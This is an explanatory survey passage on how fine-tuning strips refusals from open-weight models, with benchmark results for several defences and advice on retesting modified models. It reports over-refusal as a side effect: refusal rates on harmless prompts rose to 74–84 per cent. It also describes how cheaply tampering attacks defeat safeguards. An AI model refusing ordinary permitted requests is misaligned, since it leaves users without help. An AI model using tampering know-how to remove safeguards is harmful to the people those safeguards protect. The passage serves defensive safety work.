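Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can try to make its refusals harder to remove. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama 3 with published defences. It scored answers from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly they met harmful requests, and searched for the most damaging training settings that kept general ability within 10 per cent of its original level. With those settings, every model scored above 0.74.

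The undefended Llama reached 0.88 in the worst case. A defence called CRL reduced this only to 0.87, but it did more against accidental damage, lowering the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. Another defence, TAR, which trains the model against simulated tampering, cut the worst case to 0.76, but the model scored only about 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 45 per cent for the undefended model.

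Defences did better against a mild threat. When only 2 per cent of the fine-tuning data was harmful and training lasted at most 64 steps, a tuned version of one defence, Booster, lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence could protect a company whose dataset contains a few bad examples. Against full-strength attacks, the same defence left scores of at least 0.82.

Developers of methods meant to make safety survive later modification often report that they withstand training on thousands of harmful examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the best methods last only several hundred training steps when other researchers test them. Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the pre-training data has lasted longer. The robustness gained from on-policy distillation mostly disappeared once a fifth of the new training data was harmful. An attacker may need only minutes of computing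 and tens of dollars to overcome even a safeguard that resists thousands of steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the effectiveness of these safeguards against real attacks as uncertain.

### Protecting refusals during fine-tuning

A company that fine-tunes a model for an honest purpose has better options, because it can control the training. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of refusals as forgetting and adapts methods for teaching a model new tasks without erasing old ones. *RefusalGuard* restricts changes to the internal activity linked with refusals. When used in mathematics training, it preserved safety much better than ordinary LoRA, and the model's mathematics performance remained competitive. This is encouraging given the finding by Ponkshe and colleagues that safety and general ability are hard to separate, but the method may reduce performance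 more on other tasks.

The company can also mix harmful requests and refusals into its own data, but too many can make the model refuse almost anything that looks suspicious. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), training an 8-billion-parameter model only on difficult adversarial prompts cut the success rate of jailbreaks on one test from 11.5 per cent to 2.1–3.1 per cent. However, the model's refusal rate rose from 20–22 per cent to 74–84 per cent on harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks, and from 4.5 per cent to 32–36 per cent on plain harmless requests. The side effects were worse in a 3-billion-parameter model.

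As Hossain and colleagues point out, the original developer of an open model can't make anyone use these protections.

### Testing the modified model again

Retesting can reveal a loss of refusals before customers notice it, though it doesn't prevent the loss. Because the random seed can change the outcome so much, a company needs to test the exact model it plans to use, not another made the same way. The tests also need to include harmless requests, or the company could mistake excessive refusal for safety.

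Changes in individual answers can make a modified model look less safe than it is. When Kaya compared an 8-bit copy of Qwen2.5 with the original, the judge's verdict differed on 9.6 per cent of prompts, but the overall rate of harmful answers was only 0.7 percentage points higher for the copy. A tester who looked only at prompts where the copy did worse would have found many, even though it was about as safe as the original. Comparing overall rates on the same prompts avoids this mistake.

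Checks that take less work than full testing can help decide which models need it. Kadadekar built a screen from changes in how models word their refusals. It flagged all ten dangerous combinations and cleared 23 of the 45 compressed versions, but Kadadekar had tuned it on those same models and warns that it needs recalibration elsewhere. Cao and colleagues suggest using their probe, which doesn't require models to write answers and ranks versions of one model fairly well by how much their refusals have weakened. Compliance rates can't be estimated from that ranking, since five Gemma versions showed large internal changes but their compliance had risen by at most 8 points.

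A company also needs to know how the original model behaved. Google publishes no violation rates for Gemma 4, so anyone who modifies it has to run the same safety test on the original and the modified version.
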